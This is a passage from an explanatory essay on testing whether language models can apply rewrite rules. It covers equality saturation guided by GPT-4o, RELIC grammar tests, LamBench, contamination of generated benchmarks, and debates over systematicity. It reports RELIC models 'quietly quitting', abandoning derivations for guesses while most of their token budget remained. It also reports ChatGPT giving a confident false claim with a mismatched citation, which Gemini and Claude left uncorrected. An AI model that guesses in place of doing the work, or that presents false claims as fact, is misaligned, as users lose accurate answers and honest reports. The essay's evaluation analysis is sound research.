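Most of the remaining errors have little to do with symbolic rules. Mistakes in reading images account for 73% of wrong answers. In another 8%, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the altered one, or accepted a false premise. Errors in simple text procedures came mainly from small models, and in about a third of these errors, the model reached the right result but then wrote a different final answer.

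The amount of written reasoning mattered much more for tasks with mathematics and symbols. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon wrote fewer than 30 reasoning tokens per question on average, and their consistency on these tasks fell by around 40 points. Gemini 4 Neon wrote almost 800 tokens and lost less than two points. GPT-6 Astra wrote only 65 and lost less than a point, so some models need far less written reasoning than others. Eight of the task families require the same skill as a rewriting test, which is manipulating symbols by rule while ignoring their meaning. Higher effort raised consistency on these eight by an average of 26 points across the 18 models.

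## Tests in which the model must find the derivation

In most of the rewriting tests described so far, the solver either had only one possible step or could take any legal one, so it only had to carry out steps correctly. In other tasks, the solver is given a goal, and a legal step can lead away from it, so the solver has to search for a sequence of steps that reaches the goal.

### A small factorisation

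The expression x·x + x·y + x·z + y·z equals (x + z)·(x + y). A solver who may take out common factors and reorder sums and products can show this in four steps:

```
(x·x + x·y) + (x·z + y·z)
x·(x + y) + (x·z + y·z)      take out x
x·(x + y) + (x + y)·z        take out z
x·(x + y) + z·(x + y)        reorder the last product
(x + z)·(x + y)              take out x + y
```

Each step is easy, but the first choice matters. An obvious first step is to factor x out of the first three terms, which gives x·(x + y + z) + y·z. The two parts of this sum have no common factor, so the solver has to multiply out again.

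Reordering makes the search much larger. A sum of n different terms can be written in (2n − 2)!/(n − 1)! ways, counting both order and brackets, which gives 120 for four terms. Three of the products above also have two possible orders each, so the expression has 960 forms before any factoring. The nine-term expansion of (u + v + w)·(x + y + z) has about 266 billion such forms.

Checking a proposed derivation line by line is easier than finding one, because the work depends on the derivation's length and not on the number of routes the solver could have taken. However, this check can only confirm that a goal is reachable, since failing to find a derivation doesn't prove that none exists.

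### E-graphs with a language model as guide

An ordinary rewriting engine discards an expression after rewriting it, but equality saturation keeps both the old and new versions. It stores them in an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal into classes. Each operator in an e-graph takes whole classes as inputs, so a small graph can represent many expressions. For example, if x + y and y + x are in the same class, one product of that class with itself represents four different expressions.

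The engine applies every rule wherever it matches, adds the results to the graph, and repeats this until nothing new appears or it reaches a limit. It never has to choose between steps, so it can't get stuck as the solver did above. But with enough terms to reorder, even an e-graph becomes too large.

In *Equality Saturation Guided by Large Language Models*, Peng, Ji and Xiong (2025) present LGuess, a method for keeping the graph small. It runs the engine briefly, uses GPT-4o to pick a promising expression from the graph, and starts a new graph from that expression. The engine can supply a valid derivation of anything in its graph, so a bad choice by GPT-4o may waste time but can't produce a false result.

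One of their examples is to simplify (x + y)² in a number system where a + a = 0 for every a. The answer is x² + y², because x·y and y·x cancel. A full derivation takes 13 steps. GPT-4o gave the right answer but couldn't write a valid derivation. LGuess went through these intermediate expressions, and the engine filled in the steps between them:

```
(x + y)²
(x + y)·(x + y)
(x·x + y·x) + (x·y + y·y)
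(x·x + 0) + y·y
x² + y²
```

A realistic e-graph represents far too many expressions to list in a prompt. LGuess therefore draws a candidate at random and asks GPT-4o whether it is closer to the goal than the best expression so far. It also keeps a table of each symbol's probability at each position under its parent operator. After each answer, it raises the probabilities for parts of the better expression and lowers those for parts of the worse one. In the example, GPT-4o prefers (x + y)·(x + y) to (y + x)². If the program doubles or halves a probability for each occurrence, this one answer makes x + y 64 times as probable as y + x. Later candidates then mostly use one order, which removes much of the pointless reordering.

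Peng and colleagues tested LGuess on 320 factorisation problems. Their generator multiplied two to five sums, drawn from two to five variables, then expanded the product and shuffled it. LGuess solved 255 problems within the 150-second time limit, equality saturation alone solved 204, and GPT-4o alone solved 3. On the 80 problems with at least four factors and four variables, LGuess solved 30 and equality saturation alone solved 2.

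GPT-4o's score of 3 measures how often it wrote out a complete derivation, including every reordering, so it may have been able to factorise more than three of the expressions. Peng and colleagues found that it often skipped steps or used rules that weren't on the list. In the example, it went straight from (x + y)·(x + y) to the expanded form, skipping five steps, as most people would.

It is also unclear how much of LGuess's advantage came from GPT-4o. Restarting from a single expression keeps the graph small whichever expression is chosen, and Peng and colleagues credit the gain on hard problems to working in phases. A useful control would run the same phases but pick the expression at random, or always pick the shortest.

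### Does this grammar generate this string?

Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RELIC*, tested search with no engine to help. The model receives a context-free grammar, which is a set of rewrite rules that each replace a single symbol, and has to decide whether the rules can turn the start symbol S into a given string. In RELIC, a rule replaces a placeholder either with two other placeholders or with a finished word such as t30. These six rules come from a problem that GPT-4.1 mini solved:

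```
S   → NT5 NT2      NT0 → t30      NT5 → t23
NT5 → NT0 NT5      NT0 → t24      NT2 → t4
```

They generate the string `t30 t24 t24 t23 t4`:

```
S
NT5 NT2
NT0 NT5 NT2
NT0 NT0 NT5 NT2
NT0 NT0 NT0 NT5 NT2
t30 t24 t24 t23 t4       (five steps, one per word)
```

A string of ℓ words always takes 2ℓ − 1 steps, so even the longest strings in the test, with 50 words, need only 99. The hard part is finding those steps. There are more than 10²⁶ ways to divide 50 words into nested pairs. A standard algorithm avoids trying them all by recording which placeholders can generate each stretch of the string, beginning with single words and reusing the results for longer stretches. The number of checks is at most

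```
number of pair rules × (ℓ³ − ℓ)/6
```

where the second factor counts the ways to cut a stretch of the string in two. It is 20 for five words and 20,825 for 50. With 500 pair rules, a 50-word string could therefore need about ten million checks.

Petty and colleagues varied the difficulty through the length of the string and four properties of the grammar: the number of words, of placeholders, and of rules of each kind. They kept all four below 500. They generated about 1,000 grammars and kept the 200 in which these properties were least correlated, to compare their effects. For each grammar and each length from 1 to 50, they aimed for ten strings that the grammar generates and ten that it doesn't. The invalid strings were random sequences of words. The generator can also make harder invalid strings by slightly changing valid ones, but this experiment didn't use them.

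The scores give valid and invalid strings equal weight, so guessing earns 50%:

| Model | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.4% | 1.9 |
| o4-mini | 59.2% | 3.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 54.1% | 3.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.9% | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.8% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.7% | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.9% | 3.3 |

Solving 41% of the questions and guessing on the rest would match o3's score. The OpenAI models date from spring 2025, so these figures don't show what current models can do. The DeepSeek model's score is also a poor measure of its ability, because its replies could be no longer than 2,048 tokens.

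Accuracy fell steeply once strings were 5 to 15 words long, and every model was at or below chance as the number of pair rules approached 500. Some models also favoured one answer. GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini accepted nearly all strings of 50 words, while GPT-4.1 rejected most strings of any length.

### From derivations to guesses

The three GPT-4.1 models show their reasoning, so Petty and colleagues could examine how the models' methods changed. They had GPT-5 classify each reply as rule-based if it gave a full derivation or a rigorous argument that none exists, and as heuristic if it relied on something like the string's length. GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human judges on 83% of a sample of 62 replies. The share of rule-based replies peaked on short strings and then fell quickly as strings got longer.

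The amount of reasoning followed a similar pattern. For the five OpenAI models, it peaked on strings of 4 to 12 words, at only about 10% of the token limits, and declined on longer strings. If the models had kept using a valid method, the amount should have continued to grow.

OpenAI hides the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but their token counts rose and fell in the same way. Petty and colleagues conclude that these models must also have started guessing, which they call "quiet quitting". The drop in accuracy makes this plausible, but the token counts are weaker evidence than the visible reasoning. A long random string can be easier to reject than a short one, because it is more likely to contain two neighbouring words that can never occur together, and a solver can correctly stop after finding one such pair. Separate token counts for valid and invalid strings would help to distinguish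 guessing from correct early rejection.

Guessing may be sensible on the largest problems, since no model could write out ten million checks. But that doesn't justify the early decline, because the models began to write less while they still had about 90% of their allowance. Most checks are also unnecessary, since few placeholders can generate any given stretch.

Yes-or-no answers also hide bad reasoning. The DeepSeek model once rejected a string because it didn't contain t27, a word that wasn't in the grammar either. The string was invalid, so the answer counted as correct. Requiring a derivation with every "yes" would remove this problem for "yes" answers, though not for "no" answers, and a program could check the derivations almost instantly.

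To test whether small models had misunderstood the task, Petty and colleagues trained the two Gemma models on problems from 100 grammars with the correct yes-or-no answers. Neither model improved significantly. But this training taught them to answer immediately, in one pass through their layers. One pass probably isn't enough for strings of every length, because recognising context-free languages is at least as hard as evaluating Boolean formulas. Petty and colleagues suggest training on full derivations instead, which would better test whether small models can learn the method.

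### Writing programs in lambda calculus

LamBench, which VictorTaelin published in April 2026, asks for programs instead of derivations. They have to be in Lamb, a small language based on pure lambda calculus, in which everything is a function, including numbers and lists. The expression λx. *body* is a function with input x. To apply it, a reduction step replaces x in the body with the actual input:

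```
(λa. λb. a) p q
(λb. p) q           a is replaced with p
p                   b is replaced with q
```

The function λa. λb. a returns the first of two inputs, so it can represent "true", while λa. λb. b returns the second and can represent "false".

Sometimes a variable needs a new name before substitution. *Benchmarking AI on lambda calculus tasks*, a forum discussion, gives the example (λx. λy. x) y. The last y is a different variable from the one inside the function. Substituting it without renaming would give λy. y, which returns whatever input it gets. Renaming the inner y to t gives the correct result, λt. y, which returns the outer y for any input.

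Lambda calculus is confluent but not terminating. For instance, (λx. x x) (λx. x x) reduces to itself forever. A program has at most one normal form, but whether it reaches that form can depend on the order of steps.

In LamBench, the model writes a program and a computer reduces it. The model gets a description of the problem, the data encoding and a set of test cases, and has one attempt to write a program that produces the right output in every case. The 120 problems range from adding two numbers to solving Sudoku puzzles. Finding an expression that reduces correctly for every possible input is a search problem, and the tests make it easy to check a candidate on particular inputs. Because the prompt contains test cases, a program that just stored their answers might also pass.

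AI Beat, a website about AI, reported these scores from the first results in April 2026:

| Model | Problems solved, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 | 108 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 106 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 57 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.20 | 55 |
| GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 |

A score of 108 on 120 problems, each attempted once, has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the top four models are practically tied.

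### Are the zeros real?

AI Beat interprets the zeros as a sign that the ability appeared suddenly with a new generation of models. That would be a remarkable jump, since Claude Opus went from 0 to 108 between versions 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5 went from 0 to 88 between versions 5.1 and 5.2. The easiest problems include adding numbers in a standard encoding that lambda calculus textbooks explain. Even a model with a 5% chance of solving each problem would fail all 120 only about once in 470 runs.

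A fault in the test set-up is at least as likely. For example, if a model put extra text around its programs and the test software couldn't read them, the score would be exactly zero. Other results suggest the set-up mattered a good deal. Commenters on Hacker News noticed that GPT-5.5 had scored below GPT-5.4. The first run had apparently used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and when VictorTaelin repeated it through OpenAI's API, GPT-5.5 moved to the top. Kimi K2.6 appeared in the results twice, under slightly different names and with very different scores.

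None of this proves that the zeros are errors, and neither AI Beat nor the commenters identify a cause. Examining the failed programs would probably settle the question. Until someone does, it would be wise to treat the three zeros as missing results.

The commenters also discussed why every model had failed to write a fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm for splitting a signal into frequencies. One pointed out that published versions rely on arrays that a program can modify, which pure lambda calculus doesn't have. Another said the problem description was too brief to make clear which kind of numbers it meant. If the second commenter is right, the failures were partly due to the prompt.

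LamBench's fixed set of problems and its reference solutions are public, so models trained after April 2026 may have seen them. VictorTaelin has also written a tutorial on implementing this Fourier transform in lambda calculus. A Hacker News commenter suggested generating random lambda expressions instead. Like the lambda task by Sileo and colleagues, this would protect against leaked answers, but it would test whether a model can reduce expressions rather than write programs.

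### A false claim about a rewriting system

Language models can also give wrong answers to questions about rewriting. In an appendix to the June 2026 collection of open problems, Kfoury describes looking for algebraic structures that have no finite convergent system, even though an algorithm can decide whether two strings are equal. ChatGPT suggested the Baumslag–Solitar group BS(1,2), whose strings consist of a, t and their inverses and obey the equation t·a·t⁻¹ = a². It claimed that this equation leads to an endless series of critical pairs that no finite set of rules can resolve.

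Kfoury noticed errors and asked Gemini and Claude to correct the answer, but they suggested only minor changes. The claim is false, because a finite convergent system for BS(1,2) does exist. With A for the inverse of a and T for the inverse of t, it has eight rules:

```
aA → nothing     tT → nothing     aat → ta      aT → Taa
Aa → nothing     Tt → nothing     At  → atA     AT → TAA
```

The left-hand sides overlap in only 12 ways, and in each case further steps bring the two results together. For example, two rules apply to `aAt`, and both routes end at `t`:

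```
aAt  →  t
aAt  →  aatA  →  taA  →  t
```

Since the system also terminates, Newman's lemma shows that it is convergent.

ChatGPT had also attributed its claim to the mathematicians Hermiller and Meier, whose work in fact constructs rewriting systems for groups of this kind. The paper it cited was about something else. Kfoury suspects that the error came from confusing the property in question with automaticity, which BS(1,2) does lack.

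This is a single incident, and Kfoury doesn't give the model versions, so it can't show how often such errors occur. Gemini and Claude were also reviewing a confident answer, so this doesn't amount to three independent opinions. Experts make mistakes too, as when Kfoury says that the mathematician Craig Squier found structures of the desired kind that are defined by a single equation, which would settle a question that the same document lists as open.

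The form of the question made the error harder to catch. A program can't confirm that no finite convergent system exists by trying every candidate, because there are infinitely many. If Kfoury had instead asked for a convergent system for BS(1,2), the models would have had to supply rules, and a program could have checked every overlap.

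## What a good score can show: recall, practice, shortcuts or understanding

Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 newly drawn A::B strings right. (A::B is VictorTaelin's system in which tokens such as A# and #B cancel or change places.) There are at least four possible explanations:

- It remembers the answers, because the same strings were in its training data.
- It has practised on many other A::B strings.
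- It uses a shortcut that works on most randomly drawn strings.
- It can apply any stated rule, by working out what each variable stands for and making the replacement.

The explanations can overlap. Practice is part of a model's history and not a method, so it may have taught the model a shortcut, a reliable procedure for A::B alone, or a general skill. To tell these apart, a tester has to change more than the strings. The table gives the results to expect, ignoring occasional slips:

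| How the model finds its answers | New A::B strings | Unusual A::B strings | One rule changed | Unfamiliar system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers them | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Shortcut for typical strings | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Practised procedure for A::B | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Applies the stated rules | Right | Right | Right | Right |

Ten A# followed by ten #B would be an unusual string, because random strings rarely contain such long runs. To change one rule, the tester could make A# #B vanish instead of changing places, and leave the other three rules alone. The left-hand sides still don't overlap and rewriting still stops, so every string still has one answer. VictorTaelin's example then gives:

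```
B# A# #B #A B#
B# #A B#            A# #B vanished
#A B# B#            B# #A became #A B#
```

The answer under the original rules is B#, and the bracket shortcut also gives B#. A model that answers B# here has probably fallen back on a method it already had. The generator should leave out strings that have the same answer under both sets of rules.

### What fresh questions rule out

Newly generated strings rule out only remembered answers, and only if there are enough possible strings. Suppose a developer trains a model on ten million random A::B strings. At 20 tokens there are about 1.1 trillion possible strings, so the chance that a test string was among the ten million is about one in 110,000. The model has had a lot of practice at the task, but almost none of the test strings are in its training data. At 12 tokens, the same ten million would include about 45% of all possible strings,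 so a newly generated test string could already be in the training data.

Claims about generated tests often leave out this difference. Stojanovski and colleagues write that Reasoning Gym, their library of generators, "eliminates memorization concerns" because no two questions are the same. In March 2026, Sileo and colleagues called their own library, Reasoning Core, "immune to benchmark contamination" for much the same reason. They also released ten million of its examples for pre-training, the first and longest stage of a model's training, and another million for later stages.

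The claim holds for remembered answers as long as the tester generates new questions and keeps them private, but not for practice, which the release makes easier.

A tester can check for remembered answers by publishing the questions generated from one set of random seeds and keeping a second set of questions, generated from different seeds, private. Both sets come from the same generator, so they should be equally hard. If a later model does clearly better on the published set, it has probably seen those questions. This comparison can't detect practice, because practice raises both scores.

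Detecting practice requires a second, unpublished generator with rules of a similar kind and difficulty. Suppose that models from before April 2024, when A::B became well known, do equally well on A::B and the new system, but a later model does 20 points better on A::B. Practice would be a likely reason for that gap. Without the earlier models' scores, the gap would be weaker evidence, since the new system might be harder.

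### Training on generated tasks

A::B is available as training material. Stojanovski and colleagues publish an example configuration for training a model on ten equally weighted algorithmic tasks, including A::B and "string_manipulation", which also involves applying rules to strings. With 500 training steps of 32 questions each, A::B would supply about 1,600 questions, and the model would attempt each one eight times. Developers of leading models rarely disclose which generators they use, so it is hard to rule out practice for any model newer than May 2025, when the library's paper appeared.

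What practice does to other skills is a separate matter. Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to each question, a program scores them, and training makes replies like the better ones more likely. They trained it on one category of tasks at a time and tested it on others:

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
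|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Algorithms | Arithmetic | 29.6% | 45.2% |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Algebra | Algorithms | 13.5% | 20.7% |
| Logic | Games | 8.4% | 7.6% |

They take these gains as strong evidence that the training develops transferable reasoning. Some of the gains look too large for transferable reasoning to explain. Training on games soon stopped improving the model's results on games, yet its algebra score nearly doubled. The training also rewarded replies in the right format. If the model had often written answers the scorer couldn't read, learning the format would raise its score in every category. Counting unreadable replies before and after training would show how much of the gain came from learning the format.

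Transfer within a category was smaller. After training on several tasks from one category, the model's score on a task it hadn't practised rose by 11.7 points in algebra, 7.4 in algorithms and 2.0 in cognition. Stojanovski and colleagues describe the rise in games, from zero to 3.3%, as a sign of entirely new reasoning capabilities, but on a test of 50 problems that is fewer than two problems per run.

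They also trained two models on generated mathematics and tested them on established benchmarks. On MATH, a large set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%. On GSM8K, both gained half a point, well within the margin of error. Qwen's large gain on MATH calls for caution, because *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that a related Qwen model improved on problems from the same benchmark even when its rewards were random.

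Sileo and colleagues mixed generated tasks into ordinary training text instead. Their models had fewer than 100 million parameters and trained on half a billion tokens of ordinary text, plus up to the same amount of generated material. The generated material raised the probabilities the models assigned to the right answers on PlatinumBench, a collection of 15 reasoning tasks, without making them worse at predicting ordinary text. The best results came from adding half as many generated tokens as ordinary ones. But the models with generated material trained on more tokens in total, and no comparison group got the same amount of extra ordinary text, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the symbolic tasks.

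### Practice with meaningless symbols

An older experiment had better controls. Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *LIME*, trained small transformers on random strings with no mathematical content. Each example had three parts:

```
rule:            A*A + B = C
substitution:    A is a,   B is b,   C is d+e
result:          a*a + b = d+e
```

The network received two of the parts and had to produce the third. Producing the result from the rule and the substitution is the second half of a rewriting step. Another task covered the whole step. Given a+b−c and the rule A+B = B+A, the network had to find the match and write b+a−c. A harder version required applying up to five rules in sequence. Each example used randomly drawn symbols, so the network couldn't learn that a particular symbol was always a variable.

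The researchers then trained the networks on real proofs. The IsarStep task is to fill in a missing statement in a proof written for the proof checker Isabelle. Networks without the preparation got 20.4% exactly right. A mixture of the three substitution tasks raised this to 26.9%, and rewriting in several steps raised it to 28.6%, the best result of any preparation they tried. In predicting unseen lemmas for Lean, another proof checker, the mixture raised accuracy from 15.8% to 29.8%. On a third benchmark, where networks without the preparation already reached 67.7%, the best gain was only 2.2 points.

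The preparation took about two hours on one graphics processor. Practice in translating English into German used 40 times as much computation but lowered the IsarStep score to 17.2%, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gains. Stored facts about particular symbols don't explain them either, because the researchers discarded the vectors for individual symbols before the second stage. When the preparation was single-step rewriting, increasing the set of symbols from 100 to 25,000 raised the IsarStep score from 24.1% to 27.4%. This fits Li and Webb's later finding that networks trained with more symbols represent roles more abstractly.

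*LIME* is good evidence that practice can teach networks something more general than skill at the practised task, but it is less certain what they learned. After the practice, the networks trained on 820,000 proof examples before being tested, so the practice may have helped them learn about proofs faster without enabling them to apply a new rule immediately.

### Learning to imitate a machine

In *The Imitation Game*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on short problems carries over to longer ones. For each of 18 tasks, such as adding long numbers, searching a sorted list and finding shortest paths, they wrote a program that solves the problem and prints its work as a chain of thought. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B to write the same kind of text.

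The printed work imitates a Turing machine by showing every pass through a loop in order, keeping each step small, and starting each step with a copy of the data that step needs. In a search for −5259 in a list of 11 numbers, for example, each step copies the target and the part of the list still under consideration, compares the target with the middle number, and states which half to keep. Because of the copying, the model doesn't have to look up distant data and calculate with it at the same time.

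Most tasks had 100,000 training examples, all short. For addition, the training numbers had 10 to 30 digits:

| Written method | 10–30 digits | 31–40 digits | 41–50 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-like steps | 97.0% | 92.5% | 86.5% |
| Digits with position labels | 57.0% | 34.5% | 24.0% |
| Digits in reverse order | 39.5% | 35.5% | 35.0% |

If each digit had the same chance of error at every length, 97% accuracy on the short sums would imply about 93% on the longest ones. The model actually scored 86.5%, which suggests that it became only somewhat less reliable per digit beyond the lengths it had practised. On a number-comparison task, it got 90.0% of the longest problems right, against 38.6% for the same model without the training.

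Leaving out any of the three features lowered accuracy. On one of the harder tasks, the score on the longest problems fell from 62% to 30.8% without the copying, and to 11.2% when the steps were no longer written out in order. Conversational phrases such as "let's perform the search step by step" made little difference.

In a caption, Hua and colleagues describe the test problems as 5 to 10 times longer than those in training. By the ranges in the paper's appendix, the longest test problems were 1.7 to 5 times as long as the longest training problems. They also found that adding a few longer problems to the training set usually brought scores on long problems close to their maximum. So a tester who doesn't know what lengths a model practised on can't tell whether a good score on long derivations shows generalisation.

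The skill hardly transferred to other tasks. Training the model on some tasks brought no significant improvement on another that uses the same type of algorithm. Sileo and colleagues cite a similar result from planning, where training on a block-stacking puzzle didn't carry over to minor variations of it. A model can learn to carry out one procedure accurately, even on longer inputs than those it was trained on, without learning to carry out procedures in general.

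Reasoning Gym's results look more favourable to transfer, but its models were trained on many tasks at once and had to find their own methods, while Hua and colleagues' model was trained to copy a fixed method for each task. Hua and colleagues also report that o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, solved the problems well, so their study doesn't imply that a model needs this sort of training, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what o4-mini was trained on.

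### Pattern matching with variables

Applying a rewrite rule is pattern matching, and a rewriting engine does nothing else. People who doubt that models understand rules often say that they only match patterns, which is therefore a poor test of whether a model understands rewrite rules.

A solver needs patterns with variables to apply a rule to any term, including one it has never seen. If it has only learned how particular strings usually change, it will fail when the strings look different. The rule xor(x, x) → F tests this well. If the two inputs to xor are 50-symbol terms that differ in one place, the rule doesn't apply, even though the expression looks almost identical to one where it does.

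This can be put more precisely. Let M(R, e) be the model's answer for the rules R and the expression e, and let NF(R, e) be the correct normal form. Let π be a renaming that gives every symbol a new name and never gives two symbols the same one. A solver that goes only by the stated rules meets two conditions:

```
renaming:        M(π(R), π(e))  =  π(M(R, e))
changed rules:   M(R′, e)       =  NF(R′, e)
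```

The renaming condition requires that when the names in a question change, the answer stays the same except for the new names. Meeting this condition isn't enough by itself, because a model that always copies its input also meets it, as does the bracket shortcut for A::B, which works equally well with the letters C and D. Both fail the second condition, where the right answer changes with the rules.

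No model or person meets either condition without exception. A useful claim about a model therefore has to state a range, such as "95% of derivations with up to 50 steps, under newly drawn rules with terms of up to 100 symbols". If that range covers many kinds of new rule sets, it doesn't matter much whether the model learned to handle them by practising on others, just as a pupil's skill at algebra still counts if it came from doing homework.

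### The argument from invariance

Experiments with renamed symbols often serve as evidence in an argument of this form:

1. Anyone who grasps a set of rules is unaffected by a renaming of its symbols.
2. Language models are affected.
3. So language models don't grasp the rules.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true and "unaffected" means the same in each.

The first premise, taken literally, is false of people. Andrew Lampinen, a researcher with a background in cognitive science, writes in the 2026 essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* that when adults learn something new in an experiment, their answers may agree with the systematic rule only 70% to 90% of the time. In one of Lampinen's studies, people who had worked through examples from group theory, a branch of algebra, did little better than chance when they then judged formal statements about the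 general case. Unfamiliar spelling also appeared to lower people's scores in Khouja and colleagues' language puzzles, though the estimate was uncertain.

A defender of the argument can reply that such errors are slips. Someone who knows the rules can still get a renamed problem right with enough time and care, and will accept a correction once someone points to the rule. This reply makes the first premise much more plausible, but a lower score after renaming is no longer enough to establish the second. The model must still fail when it has room to work, and its errors must be more than slips.

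Scores on long problems are especially misleading because a small drop in the model's reliability at each step can look like the loss of an ability. Scoring single steps, or each line of a whole derivation, is a better test of whether the model has stopped using the rules.

Tokenization also complicates the second premise. Renaming preserves a problem's structure but may produce more awkward tokens, which could make the problem harder for the model to read. But tokenization doesn't explain every failure, as the results with exchanged operators in PLSemanticsBench showed.

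The second premise is also about language models in general, but results in the same test varied between models. Some failed almost completely after the exchange, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had serious trouble only with very long programs. If grasping rules were all or nothing, we'd have to say whether Gemini grasps them, and either answer would ignore some of the evidence. Similarly, a pupil who adds reliably in base 10 but makes mistakes in base 9 knows something about carrying, but has learned it partly as a set of facts about tens.

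A weaker version of the argument still holds despite these objections. If two versions of a task need the same steps and are equally easy to read, a large difference in how reliably the model performs each step shows that its success on the easier version depended partly on familiar symbols. This conclusion applies only to the model and range of tasks tested, and the dependence can be larger or smaller.

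### Systematic minds or learned skills?

The first premise dates back at least to 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic. According to Lampinen's essay, they held that a person who understands one sentence will also understand another with the same structure and equally familiar words. Their explanation was that the mind builds representations of sentences from representations of their parts. They concluded that a neural network could think systematically, if at all, only by implementing a symbolic system.

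*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) makes a more recent sceptical argument that doesn't depend on any theory of how the mind works. It starts from the fact that many tests for models were designed for people. People misunderstand concepts in familiar ways, so someone who answers a few key questions correctly almost certainly understands the concept. A model may misunderstand in ways no person would, and then the same answers are much weaker evidence of understanding. In the paper's best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognised that its own word didn't rhyme.

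Similarly, a tester who asked only PLSemanticsBench's multiple-choice questions about what the rules mean would have badly overestimated many of the models. Still, people can also state a rule, break it on the fortieth step and notice the mistake afterwards. The argument is strongest for tasks of one or two steps, where someone who can explain the rule would hardly ever get it wrong.

*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* defends the opposite view. Lampinen argues that exact symbol manipulation is not innate in people but "something we learn with effort". People are good at recognising patterns and rather bad at logic, so they write symbols down and break a hard inference into steps simple enough to see at a glance. With practice they can do some of this in their heads, though only approximately. On this view, we should expect errors from any system that learns to use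 symbols, and those errors don't prove that it lacks a special faculty that people have.

Lampinen cites recent results in mathematics as support. General-purpose language models have found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for almost 90 years, and have settled another long-standing problem about distances between points. Google DeepMind's 2024 system for the International Mathematical Olympiad worked in the formal language Lean and reached the silver-medal standard. A year later, a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold. Lampinen concludes that removing the strict symbolic structure improved the results.

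The new theorems rule out the idea that models can only repeat known answers, but they are weaker evidence about rewriting. Good guesses about where to look help in finding a proof, and a checker can discard the bad ones. A 100-step derivation leaves nothing to guess, and a single error invalidates it. The comparison between the two Olympiad systems is also weak evidence for Lampinen's explanation, because the underlying models improved a great deal that year.

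The two sides agree on most of the facts but differ on what counts as grasping a rule, and people may not meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirement either. The graded view can be tested, though. If symbol use is a learned skill, models should depend less on familiar symbols as their training becomes more varied and they get more room to work. The results of *LIME* and of Li and Webb fit this prediction, as do the differences between weaker and stronger models in PLSemanticsBench. If varied training stopped helping while models still failed on short, clearly stated problems with renamed symbols, the sceptics would have a much stronger case.

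### With or without code

A model that can run programs doesn't need to rewrite anything itself, because a rewriting engine carries out a million steps as reliably as ten. VictorTaelin's contest prohibited code for this reason. One could object that the prohibition is artificial, since nobody would use a language model for long derivations that a short program could do.

*RLVE* (2025), which introduces 400 generated training tasks, gives a reason to leave out tools. A sorting program is faster and more reliable than a model, but the aim is to train the reasoning behind sorting, in the hope that it will help with other problems. That justifies prohibiting tools in training if the skill does transfer. In a test, whether to allow them depends on what the tester wants to find out.

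Without code, a rewriting test measures how reliably a model carries out steps in its own text. With code, it measures whether the model can turn the rules into a correct program. This is less trivial than it sounds. Take the rules from the earlier example, `ab → c` and `bc → a`, with the instruction to use the lowest-numbered rule that applies, at its leftmost match. A hasty program might replace every `ab` in the string, then every `bc`, and repeat. For `bcbc` it gives the wrong answer:

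```
one step at a time:    bcbc  →  abc  →  cc
hasty program:         bcbc  →  aa
```

The first replacement creates `ab`, which takes priority, but the program has already replaced both copies of `bc`. Such a mistake affects many strings under the same rules, so a test that allows code needs many different rule sets more than it needs long derivations.

Length affects the two kinds of test very differently. Suppose a model writes a correct engine for 95% of rule sets, and has a step reliability of 99.9% when it works by hand:

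| Steps | By hand | With code |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 97% | 95% |
| 100 | 90% | 95% |
| 500 | 61% | 95% |

Below about 50 steps, this model does better without code. Choosing when to use code is a separate skill, and a good model should have it. The choice matters in practice. On ASyMOB, a set of altered algebra problems, code helped weaker models a great deal but made some strong ones worse.

A third option is to supply a correct engine and let the model choose which rule to apply and where. The engine prevents illegal steps, so the test measures only how well the model searches for a route to the goal. This would suit factorisation but be pointless for A::B, where every legal route leads to the same answer.

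Allowing tools doesn't make a test less relevant to symbolic ability. According to Lampinen, people do most of their exact symbol work with outside help, even if only a pencil, and a chain of thought gives a model something similar. A test that forbids both written steps and code is closer to mental arithmetic. Comparing scores from different conditions, or not knowing which condition applied, causes confusion. Some commercial systems can run code without showing it to the user, so a tester who wants to measure what a model does without tools has to switch them off and confirm that they are off.
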